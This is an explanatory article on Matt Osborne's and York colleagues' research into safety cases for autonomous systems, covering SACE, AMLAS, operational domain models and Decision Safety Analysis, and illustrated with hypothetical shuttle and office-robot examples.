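# Matt Osborne on safety cases for autonomous systems

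## What is a safety case, and why does Osborne think autonomy makes one harder to build?

Matt Osborne is a safety engineering researcher associated with the University of York in England. He studies autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless passenger shuttle or a robot that finds its own way around an office. He asks how engineers can argue, with evidence, that such a system is safe enough to use. In aviation, rail, defence and other industries where failure can kill, engineers often set out that argument in a safety case. Much of Osborne's published work examines how a safety case must change when a machine takes over decisions that a person used to make.

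Osborne worked in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, whose successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024. He is a visiting fellow at the Centre and an independent consultant. His doctoral thesis, Osborne (2024), *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, examines why attempts to improve the work of software safety engineers have so often disappointed. He wrote most of his other work with co-authors, including all seven of his York publications listed in the university repository White Rose Research Online in December 2025. He was first author of four of those. He is also listed third of seven authors on York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026).

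### The argument and its parts

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Osborne is seventh of the article's ten authors, all York researchers. "Acceptably" means that some risk will remain. The environment matters just as much because the same humanoid robot might assist residents in a retirement home or work in a factory, and its hazards would differ so much that one safety case could not cover both.

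A safety case is usually meant to support a decision about whether to put a system into use, and a regulator may examine it. With only test reports, the regulator would have to guess why the engineers think the tests are enough. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, a York professor who also worked on SACE, argues that a safety case for an AI system makes implicit reasoning explicit, so that other people can question the evidence and check for whom, and under what conditions, the assumptions hold.

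Engineers can write the argument as prose, but many draw it as a diagram. The University of York's High Integrity Systems Research Group developed the most widely known notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN's reference document is now the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network. A GSN diagram puts the conclusion first. As the UK Ministry of Defence explains in *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, arguments and evidence then support that top-level goal in increasing detail.

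Suppose a company wants a robot to deliver parcels inside one office building. A rectangle at the top of the diagram holds the claim that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver parcels in this building. A rounded box beside it holds the context, which here is the floors, the working hours and the kinds of people the robot will meet. A parallelogram below the claim holds the strategy, a sentence explaining how the engineers will break the claim down. They might make a separate argument for each hazard. One of the resulting smaller claims could be that the robot will not hit a person who steps out from behind a blind corner. A circle under this smaller claim points to the evidence, perhaps the results of trials at every corner on the robot's route.

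A reader could follow all of this and still doubt the trials. The trial robot may not have run the same software as the one now in the building, or perhaps nobody walked round the corner quickly or carrying a large box. Engineers mark where such doubts apply with an assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square. Here it sits on the line between the claim and the trial results, and it refers to a separate argument about why those results deserve confidence. The main diagram can then focus on the robot's safety.

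Much of the delivery robot's diagram would also suit a hospital or warehouse robot. If the engineers replace the particulars with blanks for the system, its environment and its hazards, they have an argument pattern, which another team can fill in for a different machine. York's guidance relies heavily on these patterns. McDermid and colleagues describe a process in which engineers end each phase by completing a pattern with the documents they have just produced. A pattern saves a team from inventing the structure of the argument each time, but it doesn't improve a weak document used to fill one of the blanks.

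### Who understands, and who decides

None of this is specific to autonomous systems. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) explain what autonomy changes using an accident model, a diagram of how a system's ordinary operation can end in harm. The system senses its environment, interprets the sensor data by combining it with other information into a model of its surroundings, decides how to respond, and acts on the decision. It repeats these four steps continuously as its surroundings change. Some of the available actions lead to accidents, so designers put barriers, which are checks of various kinds, at several points in the process to stop a failure from causing one.

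The middle two steps, understanding and deciding, are easy to confuse. Osborne and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a vehicle that may have something in its path. In the understanding step, the system determines whether an object is there. It then decides what to do, which may depend on the weather and on other road users.

In a conventional system, people do both of these jobs, directly or indirectly. An operator looks at the sensor readings, forms a mental picture and chooses what to do. Software that appears to decide is either applying rules that engineers fixed in advance or making suggestions while a person keeps watch. An autonomous system does both jobs itself. Its designers don't write down the decision beforehand, but leave the system to determine the best action from its own picture of the environment. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of autonomy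 varies between systems, and they confine their argument to systems with no human oversight.

Handing over these steps can open new routes to an accident. Their example is an office robot that does not know that blind corners or water on the floor are dangerous, which an adult would allow for without instructions. Doing so can also add new causes of a familiar hazard, as when a robot fails to detect a door because the door is transparent.

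Osborne and colleagues draw two consequences for safety. First, the system loses a human operator who can use general intelligence and knowledge of the context to react safely to events the designers did not foresee. Traditional systems in complicated surroundings rely heavily on this ability, often implicitly. Without the operator, the machine has to respond safely in every situation within its operating domain, although designers often cannot specify that domain completely in advance. Osborne and colleagues conclude that this could introduce many new causes of hazards.

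The second consequence is that responsibility for safe decisions shifts from human factors to safety engineering. When a person decides, the safety of the decision belongs mainly to human factors, the discipline that studies how people perform and make mistakes at work. Its remedies include procedures, training and supervision. Once a person no longer decides, Osborne and colleagues write, safe decision-making "becomes a purely technical issue", and safety engineers have to bring it into their own process more explicitly than before. There is plenty of research on human decision-making, but it does not settle how to do this.

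In the office example, if a person drove the parcels around on an electric cart, the claim about blind corners could rest partly on the driver's training and on a rule about slowing down. Most readers would also assume, without any argument, that the driver had enough sense to avoid a wet floor. A safety case for the robot can't rely on either, so it needs claims about what the robot detects and chooses to do in situations that nobody has fully listed. This is the main reason Osborne thinks autonomy makes a safety case harder to build.

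A robot that never tires might well have a better safety record than the cart driver and still be harder to make a safety case for, because the case has to include things that readers used to take for granted about people. The paper does not compare accident rates or imply that autonomous systems cause more harm than people do, and its model includes accidents caused by human decisions too.

"Purely technical" also goes too far if it describes the whole system, because people still share the corridor with the robot, maintain it and choose its routes. York's own High Integrity Systems group lists the safety of interactions between humans and autonomous systems among its research aims. The phrase fits the decision itself when no one oversees it, but not a hospital system that recommends a diagnosis to a doctor. In that case, Habli treats the doctor's ability to detect bias in the machine's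 output as part of the context that determines safety.

### What existing safety engineering still offers

Some autonomous systems have long had good safety records. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control train movements. Osborne and colleagues had made a similar exception in 2022 for automated passenger railways, which they thought could reasonably rely on classical safety techniques. So the difficulty comes from the absence of a driver combined with surroundings that the designers do not control.

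A second difficulty, according to McDermid and colleagues, is that the purpose of the newer systems is often only partly defined. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way. For an autonomous vehicle, somebody has to work out beforehand which of those details matter for safety, or trust the machine to supply them. Machine learning, in which engineers train a system on examples rather than writing its rules, makes the problem worse. The examples take the place of a definition of the task, and the trained system then encounters roads or patients that were not among them. McDermid and colleagues rank this incomplete definition second, however. They consider the most fundamental challenge to be that the machine making the decisions lacks the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up.

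Even so, the ten authors hold that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, though these need to be supplemented with new methods. Engineers should still look for single points of failure, components whose breakdown would be enough to cause an accident, and remove them or limit their effects. They can still use conventional methods on conventional parts and trace how the failure of each component affects the whole system. They must also analyse the two steps that people used to perform. This means looking for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision, and for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The two kinds of problem need different remedies, since a better sensor may help a robot that misses glass doors but won't help one that detects a person and drives on.

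A safety case for an autonomous system also has to cover old and new hazards together. Losing communications or propulsion is an ordinary failure that engineers have analysed for decades, but it may be much harder to manage on a vessel with no crew aboard to respond. The article therefore treats the arguments about autonomy as an extension of the conventional safety case, with links between the two, rather than as a separate document.

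The 2022 paper states more strongly that for complex environments "a different approach is required". In practice the two positions differ little, because Decision Safety Analysis, the method Osborne and colleagues went on to propose, builds on established hazard studies. Both positions are reasonable engineering judgements about which parts of the older discipline still apply. But a supplement can still take a great deal of work, and this one covers the steps where a conventional safety case could most often rely on a person.

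### Is machine intelligence still narrow?

One premise of the 2022 argument is now dated. Osborne and colleagues supported their first consequence, about surprises, by observing that machine intelligence is "typically very narrow in nature": machines do well at very specific tasks and generalise poorly to situations that nobody anticipated. That was a fair description of most robots at the time, but it does not fit the large language models that Habli discusses, which developers often present as general-purpose systems.

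Breadth weakens the conclusion much less than it weakens the premise. A model may handle many tasks and still go wrong when something unforeseen happens. Even a perfect test score would not rule this out, because testers can only set tasks they have thought of, and a safety engineer worries about the rest. A safety case that credits a general model with the cart driver's good sense would need evidence of how the model behaves in unforeseen situations, and a success rate on tasks chosen in advance is weak evidence of that.

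In a paper that Osborne did not help write, Habli gives a reason to think that generality could make a safety case even harder to build. Engineers can write concrete safety requirements for a function only if someone has specified its purpose. Habli uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people intend an AI system to do and the specifications its developers work from, and he argues that models intended for every purpose inherently have this gap. With a narrow system, an engineer can name a hazard, such as misclassifying a "slow down" sign in fog, and ask how it might lead to harm. Habli calls this analysis feasible though challenging for narrow systems, but significantly more complex for general-purpose models, whose developers often deliberately avoid tying them to a defined purpose or context.

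A company that installs a general model in a delivery robot can specify the robot's purpose and the building it will work in. This supplies much of what Habli says is missing, and the definition of a safety case requires it anyway. Habli partly anticipates this point, noting that even when the use is known, the company often lacks enough access to the model and its training data to judge accurately how likely harm is. The company could still test the complete robot in its own corridors. It would learn a fair amount about common situations but rather little about rare ones, where the absence of a human operator matters most.

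Osborne's first consequence still holds, but for a different reason. In 2022 the problem was that machines could not generalise well. Some now generalise much better, and the problem is showing how far that ability extends in a particular setting before people depend on it. If someone showed that a model handled surprises at least as well as a trained operator, this part of the argument would lose most of its force. The second consequence holds however capable or general the model is, because there is no operator to train or supervise and the engineers still have to produce the evidence that its decisions are safe.

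## How is the safety argument put together, and what makes its evidence credible?

SACE is York's guidance on producing that evidence. Osborne wrote it jointly with Richard Hawkins, the first author, and five others: Rob Alexander, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid, Mark Nicholson and Mike Parsons. The first issue came out in July 2022 and version 1.1 in July 2026. The main changes in the new version are to the last stage, verification, where engineers check that the system meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues revised the documents engineers produce in this stage and redrew the argument those documents support. They list only minor changes elsewhere.

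SACE consists of argument patterns and an eight-stage process for producing the documents that fill them in. Engineers use it alongside a conventional safety process. In the main diagrams, colour marks the parts of the argument that autonomy introduces or affects most. Hawkins and colleagues offer the top-level pattern as a general form and expect a real safety case to be more detailed.

### From the top claim to the hazards

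The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers split this into a claim that the system is safe inside its operating context and a claim that it remains safe outside it. The operating context covers what the system does autonomously, where, and in which scenarios. Engineers need the second claim because an event such as a flash flood can put a vehicle outside that context without warning.

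Inside the context, engineers argue that they have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario, which is a combination of a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision that could lead to harm. They mitigate these scenarios with the safe operating concept, a specification of how the system must behave. Engineers have to show that the machine they have built behaves this way, and also that this behaviour would deal with the hazards, because a vehicle can follow a poor specification perfectly and still hurt someone.

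The word "sufficiently" appears throughout the patterns, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. They explain that defining it is difficult because people may not tolerate the same risk from a machine as from a person doing the same job, and because autonomy brings new risks to weigh against its benefits. The UK Law Commission asked the public to choose among three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Without an agreed definition, two competent reviewers could read the same evidence about a vehicle and disagree about whether it is enough.

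Hawkins and colleagues also leave law and ethics to other guidance, whose results enter SACE as criteria for acceptable risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ethical part of this gap. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, the approach combines SACE with AMLAS, York's guidance for machine-learned components, and with a framework called Principles-based Ethics Assurance. A company can then argue about safety alongside other ethical issues, though somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom. York also intends the approach for frontier and general-purpose AI models. Osborne is not one of the BIG paper's seven authors. He is connected to it through SACE, so the ethics framework and the extension to frontier models are not evidence of his own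 views.

The top claim also concerns the system's whole life, but SACE covers only the work engineers do before deployment, not safety management during operation and maintenance. A safety case built from SACE alone therefore cannot establish the top claim. Engineers can prepare for later problems by including a runtime monitor, which independently checks the system's behaviour while it runs. Hawkins and colleagues note that such a monitor could also track gradual deterioration. The operating company still needs someone who reads the warnings and has the authority to withdraw the vehicle.

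### An illustration: a shuttle at a roundabout

Suppose a British airport wants a driverless shuttle to carry passengers between a terminal and a car park. Its route includes a roundabout, where vehicles give way to traffic from the right. The hazard is based on one that Hawkins and colleagues give for an autonomous car. The route, requirements and numbers are hypothetical.

| Part of the argument | Content for the shuttle |
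|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. |
| Operating context | It carries passengers without a driver on one fixed route, in daylight and at no more than 30 km/h. |
| Hazardous scenario | The shuttle is approaching the roundabout, a cyclist is coming from the right, and the shuttle enters. |
| Safe operating concept | When a cyclist from the right could reach the shuttle's path before the shuttle has cleared it, the shuttle shall wait at the entry line. |
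| Requirement on sensing | The sensing system shall detect such a cyclist at least 48 metres away, measured along the cyclist's route. |
| Requirement on deciding | The decision software shall not command entry while the shuttle's picture of its surroundings includes such a cyclist. |
| Hazardous failure | Low sun prevents the camera from detecting the cyclist. |

The safe operating concept describes only what an observer at the roadside could see the shuttle do. Hawkins and colleagues recommend writing top-level requirements this way, without mentioning brakes or cameras, because the engineers may not have chosen those parts yet. At the next level of design, the engineers divide the work between sensing and deciding, and each has its own requirements.

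At every level, engineers make a separate claim for each requirement and support it with evidence from that level, an argument at the next level down, or both. For the requirement that the shuttle wait at the entry line, they could use trials of the complete shuttle as evidence and also argue that the sensing and decision requirements together would produce the right behaviour. SACE does not fix the number of levels. Engineers may stop early at a camera that the company buys ready-made but need to divide the software that interprets its images further.

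The 48 metres depends on how long the shuttle needs to get out of the cyclist's way. Suppose it takes one second to process what it senses and five seconds to drive clear. A cyclist riding briskly, at 8 metres per second, covers 48 metres in those six seconds. A real team would add a safety margin.

On a small roundabout, a point 48 metres back along the cyclist's route could be on the road leading into it. A requirement to "detect cyclists on the roundabout" would therefore miss some of the cyclists who matter, even though it would seem to match the requirement above it. Engineers must justify, at each level, that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues warn that merely recording a link between two requirements does not show this.

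Even a design that meets every requirement can introduce new dangers, so engineers must also show at each level that they have managed its hazardous failures. In one SACE example, the cameras on a passenger shuttle work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. At the roundabout, the same weakness could cause the vehicle to miss the cyclist. The team could change the design, restrict when the shuttle runs or add a safety requirement. A second identical camera would not help much, because the sun would affect both. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want backup components to differ from the ones they back up, which here might mean adding a radar. After changing the design, the team has to repeat the failure analysis in case the new sensor causes new problems.

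If a second shuttle were added, engineers following SACE would consider how each shuttle interacts with the other as a road user. But the guidance does not cover the extra risks that would arise if the shuttles also collaborated by sharing warnings about cyclists.

### Why believe the list of hazards?

A team that had never thought of cyclists could still have filled in every other part of the pattern and passed every test. Hawkins and colleagues address this kind of doubt with assurance claim points. They require one each for the operating context, the hazardous scenarios, the safe operating concept, and the requirements and the design at each level. Many of the patterns in SACE are confidence arguments of this sort, which Hawkins and colleagues say is because managing uncertainty is important in autonomous systems.

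The pattern for hazardous scenarios starts from the claim that the engineers have identified all of them. One branch covers how they did this, and here they must show that they correctly analysed the decisions relevant to every operating scenario and that the analysis took adequate account of the system's interactions with its surroundings. The evidence for both claims is the decision analysis report, which records the system's options at each decision point and their possible consequences.

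The shuttle's report should cover more than the obvious collision with a cyclist the shuttle fails to detect. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car may stop because it wrongly detects a cyclist, and that the vehicle behind may then run into it. If the report included missed cyclists but not false detections, a reviewer would have reason to doubt the rest of its list.

The other branch rests on a validation report. Here the engineers show that someone has checked the list for missing scenarios, that the analysis covered all the relevant road users, surroundings and decision points, and that each scenario is precise enough to derive requirements from. They could ask an independent, suitably qualified person to review the work, and could also do further analysis themselves, such as simulating the roundabout with different traffic.

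This second option is a weak point because a team that only ran more simulations could complete the argument without an outsider looking at the list. Two of the claims in the pattern already rest on a single report by the engineers who did the analysis. SACE requires the design review to be independent, and the case for requiring independence here is at least as strong. A simulation usually contains only the kinds of road user its builders thought to include, whereas an airport cycling officer might ask about people who ride the wrong way round to save time.

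The claim in the diagram covers "all hazardous scenarios", which no reviewer could fully establish. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that nobody can list every operating scenario for a complex, open environment such as an urban street. Their explanation of the pattern requires only that engineers have "sufficiently identified" the scenarios. A safety case for the shuttle should make this weaker claim and describe how the team looked for omissions. The confidence argument can't remove the doubt about whether the list is complete, but it lets a reviewer see what that doubt depends on.

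### What the 2026 revision asks of a test

Verification has its own argument pattern, which engineers apply to each requirement at each level where they use evidence. They first choose a strategy of testing, formal verification or both, and justify it. Version 1.1 adds that they must explain in the strategy how the different activities together provide adequate verification.

The test results show that the shuttle passed, but the safety argument also needs evidence that the testing was adequate. The verification plan explains why the tests were sufficient for the operating context and why the test platform was similar enough to the real vehicle. The verification log records who did what and when, along with any problems and how the team fixed them. Engineers use the log to argue that the testing process was rigorous and that the people and tools were suitable.

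Separating the plan from the log is the most useful change since 2022. In the first issue, one document called the verification log held the planned activities and the reasons for them, and engineers used it to support every claim about testing except the results. The old pattern also had no separate claim that the team had carried out the tests in a trustworthy way. A team could have described an excellent set of trials and then run half of them on an outdated version of the software. The new claim gives a reviewer a reason to ask about this, and the log should contain the answer.

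The instruction for teams that use testing still refers to claim G8.2, but in the redrawn diagram G8.2 is the claim for formal verification, so teams should follow the diagram.

The hardest thing to show is still that the tests are sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider how well the tests cover each safety requirement, the features of the surroundings (alone and in combination), the operating scenarios, and edge cases (rare, hard-to-predict events that could have serious effects). They do not say how many tests are enough, and report that there are no accepted standards for testing autonomous systems.

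Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials that represent real conditions well, and the shuttle gives way to the cyclist every time. This would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. At that rate, a shuttle that met cyclists at the roundabout 20 times a day would enter wrongly once every five days on average. That would be too often, so the team needs either far more trials or other evidence as well.

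Simulation can cheaply supply many more trials, including ones too dangerous to stage with a real rider. The engineers then have to justify the simulation itself, because even a million simulated cyclists would add little evidence if the simulated camera were never affected by low sun. Version 1.1 puts more emphasis on this justification than the first issue did.

In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to prove that a model of the system always has a specified property. They might prove that the decision software never commands entry while the shuttle's picture of its surroundings includes a cyclist who would arrive too soon. The proof would hold for every situation in the model, not just a sample. The engineers must still argue that the property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the model represents the real system and its surroundings well enough. Version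 1.1 adds a claim that they carried out the analysis in a trustworthy way, as it does for testing. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods cautiously and alongside testing. For example, a proof about the shuttle's decision software would not rule out entry in front of a cyclist whom the sensors missed.

### Where AMLAS takes over

The shuttle would probably use a machine-learned component to recognise cyclists. SACE covers requirements down to sub-systems, such as sensing, and the verification of sub-systems and the complete vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues refer engineers to AMLAS for the learned component itself.

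*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) first set out that method. Osborne was not one of its six authors. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) later presented the method in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. The method has six stages. It also has its own safety case patterns, which engineers work through as they develop the component, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

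At the roundabout, the engineers would require the people training the detector to make it find cyclists at least 48 metres away, with a stated reliability. Those people would then give the engineers an argument, backed by evidence, that the detector does this. If the requirement was wrong, and the shuttle needed 60 metres because it accelerates slowly when full, the shuttle would be unsafe even if the detector met the requirement.

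The team also needs to take care when using evidence about a component to support claims about the whole shuttle. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist in 5% of test images. If the misses were independent, it would almost never miss the same rider in ten images in a row. In practice the misses may cluster, because the low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine. An average score for the component could hide this, so the team also needs to test the complete shuttle at the roundabout when the sun is low.

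*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), which Osborne did not co-write, was written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. It examines why uncertainty remains in arguments like this one, and what gaps engineers would have to close before AI-based systems could reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. It identifies extensions to conventional methods and suggests that combining them in one framework "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. This caution is reasonable, because different kinds of evidence often share an assumption. If the shuttle's trials, simulations and proofs all assumed that cyclists ride no faster than 8 metres per second, their results could be consistent and still be wrong about a cyclist riding at 12.

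## How are the operating context and the machine's decisions analysed?

The description of where a shuttle will work should include assumptions such as how fast cyclists ride, and somebody has to decide how many of these details to write down. Osborne led two papers on this task. Both use the example of small robots that he and his co-authors were developing to carry packages around a University of York building. The building has three floors of offices, laboratories and meeting rooms, with a large goods lift in the middle. Anyone in the building can call a robot and send a package to somebody else. A central server assigns the jobs, but each robot controls its own movements. To get through doors and between floors, it communicates with the building management system, which runs the doors and the lift.

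### How much detail does the robot need?

Osborne and Hawkins (2024), in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, specify the operating context in three parts. The first is an operational domain model (ODM) of the surroundings and conditions the robot must handle safely, such as corridors, furniture, people and light. The second is the robot's autonomous capabilities, such as planning a route. The third is its operating scenarios, such as a corridor becoming too dark while the robot is following its route.

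Osborne and Hawkins complain that engineers tend to specify these parts separately. If the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, stops working, the danger depends on what the robot is doing, what is around it and what could happen next. A change to any one part therefore means checking the other two again.

Osborne and Hawkins reject writing an ODM as a list of everything the robot might ever meet. Engineers would have to classify people by height, age, clothing and headgear, and cabinets by size, colour, texture and whether light passes through them. Ten features with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, most of which make no difference to safety. Their main objection is that the robot would have to detect and classify everything on the list, so the team might buy sensors it doesn't need. The team might also over-fit the software, which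 means training it so closely on particular examples that it does badly on others.

They prefer to start with a very short description. The one for the office lists moving objects, living or mechanical, and fixed ones, such as furniture, walls and doors. At first the robot only has to detect an object and keep a safe distance from it. If it also needs to tell a person from a trolley, later analysis should show that. Moisture might matter because the wheels slip or because the camera lens gets wet, but the engineers can't know which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera, so the description can just say "moisture" at first.

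The engineers then add detail in a repeating four-part cycle, which Osborne and Hawkins adapted from Barry Boehm's spiral model of software development. In each cycle, the engineers do some design work, update the operating context, analyse its safety, and write safety requirements along with any restrictions on where or how the robot may operate. The next design decision starts the cycle again.

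For the York robots, the first version of the ODM included rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. It also recorded that the robots would work during the day and must keep out of stairways and toilets. The safety analysis led to requirements for keeping a safe distance from objects, and identified some objects that the available sensors might miss. After choosing the sensors, the team added three of these objects to the ODM: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. The team also added the brightness, angle and colour temperature of the light, taken from the building's design.

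The team then tested the sensors on the three objects in a laboratory under varied lighting, including darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in every condition. Osborne and Hawkins concluded that in darkness the robot needed at least its lidar and a sensor they call the "Point Cloud", after the sets of three-dimensional points that such devices produce. The tests are good evidence that one sensor is not enough, but they are weak evidence of how reliable the pair would be, because Osborne and Hawkins report no detection rates or numbers of trials. Still, the team might have taken much longer to consider the chair if it had started by cataloguing headgear.

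Starting small also carries a risk, because if the first draft says only "door", someone has to think to ask what the door is made of. Hawkins and colleagues warn in SACE that lidar may fail to detect a translucent door, so the ODM for an office robot should specify materials. For a shuttle in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately. Engineers who know their sensors well will probably ask such questions early, but a less experienced team could repeat the cycle several times with a description that is still too coarse.

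### The argument over the "operational design domain"

The car industry already uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Osborne and Hawkins quote six definitions that do not agree. One defines the ODD as everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another defines it as the domain in which the vehicle can operate safely. A road covered in black ice would fall within the first definition and, for most vehicles, outside the second. Osborne and Hawkins doubt that anyone could trust ODDs to demonstrate safety while such differences remain.

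Osborne and Hawkins also object to particular accounts of the ODD. Krzysztof Czarnecki, a Canadian researcher, allows an ODD to limit the vehicle's behaviour and internal state as well as its environment. Osborne and Hawkins reply that safety requirements should set those limits. Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues see the ODD's main purpose as confining safety analysis to what is necessary, provided that the models are complete. Osborne and Hawkins argue instead that the model need only be as detailed as required, while the analysis must always be complete. They accept the definition given by Siddartha Khastgir, a British researcher, that an ODD is the environment a system is designed for and able to operate safely within. But they think the term has become too confused to keep, so they propose the ODM for every kind of autonomous system.

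The reply to Czarnecki is a little awkward because the York ODM itself bans the robots from stairways. Osborne and Hawkins say that such bans come from the customer and contribute to safety only incidentally. But the ban also stops robots from falling down stairs, and a reviewer may not care that the customer asked for it.

Researchers still define the ODM differently, even at York. McDermid and colleagues describe it as analogous to the ODD, and use a different name because their approach is not restricted to road vehicles. Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, distinguish the two more sharply. They use an ODD to set out the hazards a given system can deal with, and an ODM to set out the hazards any system can expect in a given environment. Two different robots in the same building would therefore share an ODM. Under Osborne and Hawkins's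 definition, each robot's ODM would develop along with its design, and only a robot whose sensors struggled with castors would need the five-castor chair in its ODM. Anyone writing a safety case should therefore state which meaning they are using.

### When the robot leaves its domain

The robot will sometimes meet conditions outside its ODM, however carefully engineers write it. Osborne and Hawkins want to know at any moment whether the robot is inside its ODM, unsafe, or in between, where it can continue safely under restrictions such as a lower speed. They call this middle condition the reduced operational domain model (RODM). It extends a 2018 proposal by Ian Colwell and colleagues for automated vehicles with failed components. Osborne and Hawkins also cover changes in the surroundings, with or without component failures.

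In the paper's example, the robot depends heavily on its infrared camera if the lighting fails and the level drops to 11 lux or below. This is very dim, as offices usually have several hundred lux. If the camera fails as well, the robot is effectively blind. The engineers therefore need to monitor the light level, the health of the camera and the state of the lamps. (The paper's text calls these streetlights, but its diagram shows office LED lights.) The engineers also need to check that a robot told to slow down has actually done so.

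Rain can make a floor slippery or cover a lens. Osborne and Hawkins would measure the loss of friction or the blocked lens rather than the rain itself. Reliable technology exists for both measurements, whereas a weather forecast for one exact spot may come too late.

If the robot changed speed at a single threshold of 11 lux, fast-moving clouds could make it slow down and speed up repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a gap between the condition for entering a state and the condition for leaving it. For instance, the robot might slow down at 11 lux and return to normal speed only after the light had stayed above 15 lux for ten seconds. The 15 lux and ten seconds are illustrative, since Osborne and Hawkins say that safety requirements must consider hysteresis but give no values.

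In Stage 7 of SACE, engineers build the part of the safety argument that covers operation outside the ODM. They have to show that the system recognises when it is leaving the ODM, stays sufficiently safe outside it, and is safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. Hawkins and colleagues ask them to consider a system approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case the system might recognise the boundary too early or too late, identify it incorrectly, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time.

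Sensors are imperfect, so the system may have to work to a stricter boundary than the real one. In one SACE example, a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, uses a simple limit of 12 km/h. By the same reasoning, if the delivery robot's light sensor could read 3 lux too high, the robot would slow down at a reading of 14 lux.

SACE and the 2024 paper differ on whether restricted operation falls within the ODM. In the 2024 paper, a robot that enters its RODM has left the ODM. SACE uses the term "reduced operating domain" for a smaller region within the ODM, and covers it in Stage 3 as part of the safe operating concept. A robot moving slowly along a dark corridor would behave the same way under either scheme, but the evidence for that behaviour would go into a different part of the safety case. A team using both documents, which Osborne co-wrote, would have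 to choose between the two schemes.

The system also needs a minimum risk strategy, a plan for keeping the danger as low as possible once it is outside its ODM. It might return to the ODM, stop, or hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues are wary of handovers. They cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady the steering of an autonomous car, and note that people who rarely take control lose the skill. An office robot may also have nobody to hand over to. Osborne and Hawkins suggest that it might move to where it causes the least obstruction, though they don't discuss such actions in depth. A robot that could no longer see could not safely look for such a place and would probably have to stop where it was, in a dark corridor where someone might trip over it.

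### Finding the unsafe decisions

The York team began its safety analysis of the robots with Decision Safety Analysis (DSA), a method for finding hazardous scenarios that Osborne and colleagues had published in 2022. In one such scenario, the delivery robot is travelling to its destination and approaching a blind corner with a static object in its path, and it continues at its current speed. The scenario has to include the task and the surroundings as well as the decision, because the same decision could be safe in an empty corridor.

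DSA has five steps:

1. The engineers use the ODM to identify the features of the environment that matter in the scenario. Here these are the blind corner and the object.
2. They find the points where the robot must decide something, and list its options. It controls only its speed and direction, so at the corner it can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. The engineers put all this in an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart, with separate symbols for decisions and for questions the robot must answer first, such as whether there is a blind corner ahead.
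3. They combine every option with what is really there and what the robot believes is there.
4. They work out what would happen in each combination and write down the hazardous scenarios.
5. They decide how to mitigate them, through design changes or safety requirements. To look for causes, they use a HAZOP, a hazard study that applies guidewords such as "no" or "late" to each part of a model. They apply it only to the parts of the diagram that could contribute to a hazardous decision.

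At the corner, four options, two real states and two beliefs give 16 combinations. Osborne and colleagues print 14 of them, with these outcomes:

| Option | Corner present, robot believes it | Corner present, robot unaware | No corner, robot believes there is one | No corner, robot believes there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only through a planning error | Correct |
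| Continue more slowly | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only through a planning error | Safe, but only through a planning error |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but based on a mistake | Safe, but only through a planning error | Not printed |
| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not printed |

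If the robot has correct information about the corner but still drives on at full speed, the error is in its decision. Three requirements address this. The robot must take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audible and visual alerts. At that speed, a robot that took one second to react would travel 25 centimetres before it began to brake.

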